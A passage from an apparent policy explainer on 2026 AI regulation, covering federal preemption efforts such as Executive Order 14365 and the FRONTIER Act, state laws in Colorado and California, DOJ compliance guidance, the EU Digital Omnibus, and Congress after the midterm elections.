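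Colorado shows that such a replacement can happen. Its 2024 AI Act placed duties on companies that used AI for decisions such as hiring. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If EPIC is right, the new law burdens companies less than the one it replaced.

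The federal case is weaker because there was no heavier law to replace. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute, and Trump could veto one. Michael's warning makes more sense when applied to the laws that might follow a disaster. Wiblin, in *The Congress that could decide AI*, expects that a severe enough incident may make the public so angry that politicians stop trying to spare AI companies and come to see interference as desirable. A working system of incident reports might avert a heavier law, either by preventing the accident or by showing voters that someone had been monitoring the risks.

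Opponents of regulation fear that disclosure requirements will lead to further regulation. A disclosure law creates an office with staff, produces evidence of problems and gives legislators a text to amend. California made much more ambitious proposals less than 11 months after SB 53 took effect. On 18 November 2026, the state recommended legislation with safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

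The timing doesn't prove that the disclosure law caused the proposals. The Hugging Face break-in and the midterm elections both happened in between, California said it was filling a federal "gap", and Colorado moved in the opposite direction. A legislator who worries about this kind of growth could give a disclosure law an expiry date, so that it lapses unless Congress or the state renews it. The federal security programme for chemical plants had an expiry date and lapsed in 2023, although the danger remained.

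### One national standard

The administration's most ambitious reply is that a federal rule can reduce the total burden by displacing state rules, which lawyers call preemption. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it displaces. Courts can also find implied preemption, for example if a company can't obey both laws or the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose.

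A federal standard can be a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more, or a floor, which lets them require more but not less. Companies that want to follow a single set of rules favor a ceiling.

#### How much uniformity would save

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, and 131 became law. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption.

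The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. For frontier developers, the saving from uniformity is probably small, because New York copied much of California's law. The phrase "one national standard" conflates this saving with the saving from weaker requirements. As an invented example, suppose that complying with California's law costs a developer $2 million a year and that New York's differences add $0.3 million. A federal law that replaced both with California's requirements would save the developer $0.3 million a year. A weaker federal law that cost $1 million a year would save it $1.3 million, but $1 million of that would come from the weaker requirements.

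#### The December 2025 order and what followed

The White House has tried several routes to preemption, and so have its allies in Congress.

| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | In force, but no court has ruled for the administration's theory |
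| March 2026 | A White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Needs a statute |
| June 2026 | The draft Great American AI Act, with three years of preemption | Its sponsors introduced a new bill in July |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement on preemption | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | One of its two sponsors is rewriting it as a floor |

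Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, the federal programme for expanding broadband access. These funds pay for purposes other than building networks.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to win in court or persuade states to back down. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". But lawsuits can help push a state to change its law before a court rules. xAI and the Justice Department sued Colorado, which rewrote its AI Act before any court decided the cases. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act in 2025, so the lawsuits were not the only reason they changed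 it.

The task force has since become part of the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, according to Bracewell. The same body therefore handles lawsuits against state AI laws and advises on federal legislation.

In July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Relying on a federal regulatory scheme is awkward for an administration that says it is not regulating. If the June framework is voluntary and the Accord is unenforceable, California's requirement to publish a safety framework doesn't conflict with either of them. Congress could bar any regulation of frontier models, but it would have to pass a statute.

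Courts are also wary of agencies that declare on their own that federal law preempts state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had claimed, in the preamble to a rule, that federal drug labelling displaced certain state lawsuits. The Supreme Court gave the claim no weight, partly because the agency had not let states and others comment on it. The FTC asked for comments, but a policy statement still lacks the force of law. So an administration probably needs federal regulation to displace state regulation of frontier models.

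#### The federal drafts

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act, which offered something to both opponents of state AI laws and safety advocates. For three years, states would lose the power to legislate on the "development" of AI models, but they could still regulate "deployment". In return, frontier developers would have to hire auditors licensed by the federal testing centre. Transformer judged these audits stronger than Illinois', because the auditors would assess whether a developer's precautions were adequate as well as whether it followed its own framework. The draft didn't require companies to act on the findings, but an aide to Trahan said the final bill would.

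Safety advocates disagreed about the exchange. Anton Leicht argued, according to Transformer, that the bill would start to build the federal capacity that AI governance needs, and that waiting for a better bill would waste scarce time. One safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

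The FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives introduced on 23 July, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, regulate companies that use AI and set terms for state purchases.

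#### The risk of losing stronger protection

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made the main objection in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium: Weak Regulation is as Bad as None*. They warned against a federal law that would require basic disclosures and then stop states from requiring more. They had seen a similar manoeuvre when campaigners demanded bans on police use of facial recognition. Several technology companies declared support for regulation, and Washington state then passed a law, with Microsoft's backing, that provided for optional audits instead of the ban many campaigners wanted.

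A weak federal law that leaves states free to regulate adds some requirements without removing any, so "as bad as none" is too strong a description of it. A weak law that also limits what states can require can be worse than no federal law, because it overrides rules that states had passed or were about to pass. Brennan and her colleagues agree that disclosure is "necessary, and urgent", so they object mainly to what a federal disclosure law might displace.

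The length of preemption matters too. At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, called three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He has proposed a state law on safety protocols and incident reports, but he also thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association took a similar position on 22 November. Governors of both parties wanted the federal government to oversee national and international risks and leave states room to govern how people use AI. That division would make frontier safety a federal responsibility, although Congress has yet to pass a law on it.

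On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's ceiling on state regulation into a floor by preserving state laws "more protective" than the bill. Judges may find this standard hard to apply. If federal law required reports on many kinds of incident within 15 days, and a state required reports on fewer kinds within 72 hours, either law could be considered more protective.

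Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said at the same debate that companies wanted a harmonized national approach, not "preemption for its own sake." Butler answered that Congress should adopt the strongest state protections, which would leave states with less to add. Companies might then get a single standard, but one stricter than a deregulatory administration would accept.

### Clear rules and business confidence

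Officials also defend requirements by arguing that companies invest more when they know what the law expects. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how its prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said the guidance was meant to encourage safe adoption and "provide predictability". The Software and Information Industry Association had asked for a formal process months earlier, after OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 Sol.

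The memo says the department won't act as a "general regulator" of AI. It tells companies that unplanned behaviour by an AI system is not by itself a crime, and that prosecutors may give credit for a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. But it tells them to be ready to explain what their AI is authorized to do and how managers learn of incidents. Smalley reports that instructing a model to "follow the law" is not enough.

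This advice creates no new formal duty, but a company that hopes for leniency will probably treat it as a standard, which gives its compliance officer more to do. The memo also refers to the Accord's internal controls, so a pledge by six companies may affect how prosecutors judge companies that never signed it.

Michael's promised list of laws would have provided clarity more directly. On 4 November he said it would appear "in the next week or two", according to Reuters, but a month later there was still no sign of it in the press. It may have come out unnoticed, or officials may have found it harder to write than Michael expected. He also wanted a different kind of confidence from the one the Justice Department had in mind, which was public trust that "these companies are going to do the right thing". A list of existing laws may do little to build that trust if voters think the laws are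 too weak.

The objection to this reply is that established companies gain most from rules they already meet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for regulation since at least 2025. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes him as writing in September 2026 that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks worse. A rule that binds every company would let a cautious one stay cautious without losing customers to a careless one. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that in a second essay he set out five parts that AI legislation should have and described steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. If Congress required those steps, Anthropic would have less to do than its rivals.

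Brennan and colleagues see such proposals as the beginnings of "an industry-scripted federal standard". They also question how long industry support for regulation will last. Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", but 15 months later OpenAI was lobbying against a safety provision in SB 1047, an earlier California bill.

A company's motives are hard to know, but outsiders can check how its proposal would burden the company itself. The Anthropic framework that CSIS reviewed had no security requirement for model weights, which was convenient for any developer with weak security. Anthropic's later draft bill would let the government block a dangerous model, including one of Anthropic's, which would be a real burden on the company.

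Thresholds also limit the advantage these requirements give incumbents. A start-up that sells scheduling software will never train a model with 10^26 operations, so it has nothing to file under the FRONTIER Act. The disadvantage falls on the few challengers about to cross the threshold, which must build the safety teams that the leaders already have. Schruers' warning that inconsistent laws hurt small businesses applies better to other kinds of state law, such as those requiring age checks for online services.

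### The European Union's Digital Omnibus

The European Union eased some of its AI regulations in 2026 and kept others. The EU AI Act has one set of duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and medical devices, and another for general-purpose models. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

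The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by fining frontier developers. That same summer, banks that use AI to screen loan applications got more time to comply with their own obligations.

The Commission describes its programme as simplification and has promised to cut administrative burdens by at least a quarter, but it has never denied that its duties on AI models are regulation. A European developer can read in one statute which duties apply and which have been postponed, while an American developer has to piece this together from state laws, a voluntary framework, press statements and its own conversations with officials.

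Published rules can still have gaps. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Postponement also means that people whom a hiring system treats unfairly in 2027 will wait longer for the law's protection.

### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an AI bill backed by every Democrat would still need four Republican votes. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

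National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* concludes that Congress is now far less likely to preempt state AI laws, because Democrats generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Trahan has also drafted a bill that would make developers liable for some harm their systems cause while leaving state law in place. But Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes.

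The parties are less divided over AI than the president's position suggests. According to Wiblin, Republican senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have led the push for action. In the House, two Democrats and a Republican lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen members. However, Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her new version would also add disclosures and audits on the use of AI to build new models.

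Members of Congress who can't override a veto may attach AI provisions to bills the president would find hard to reject, such as the annual defence bill. They can also make demands without passing a law. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. A developer may therefore receive this request while the White House tells it to report "immediately". The only legal deadline it faces, in California, is usually 15 days.
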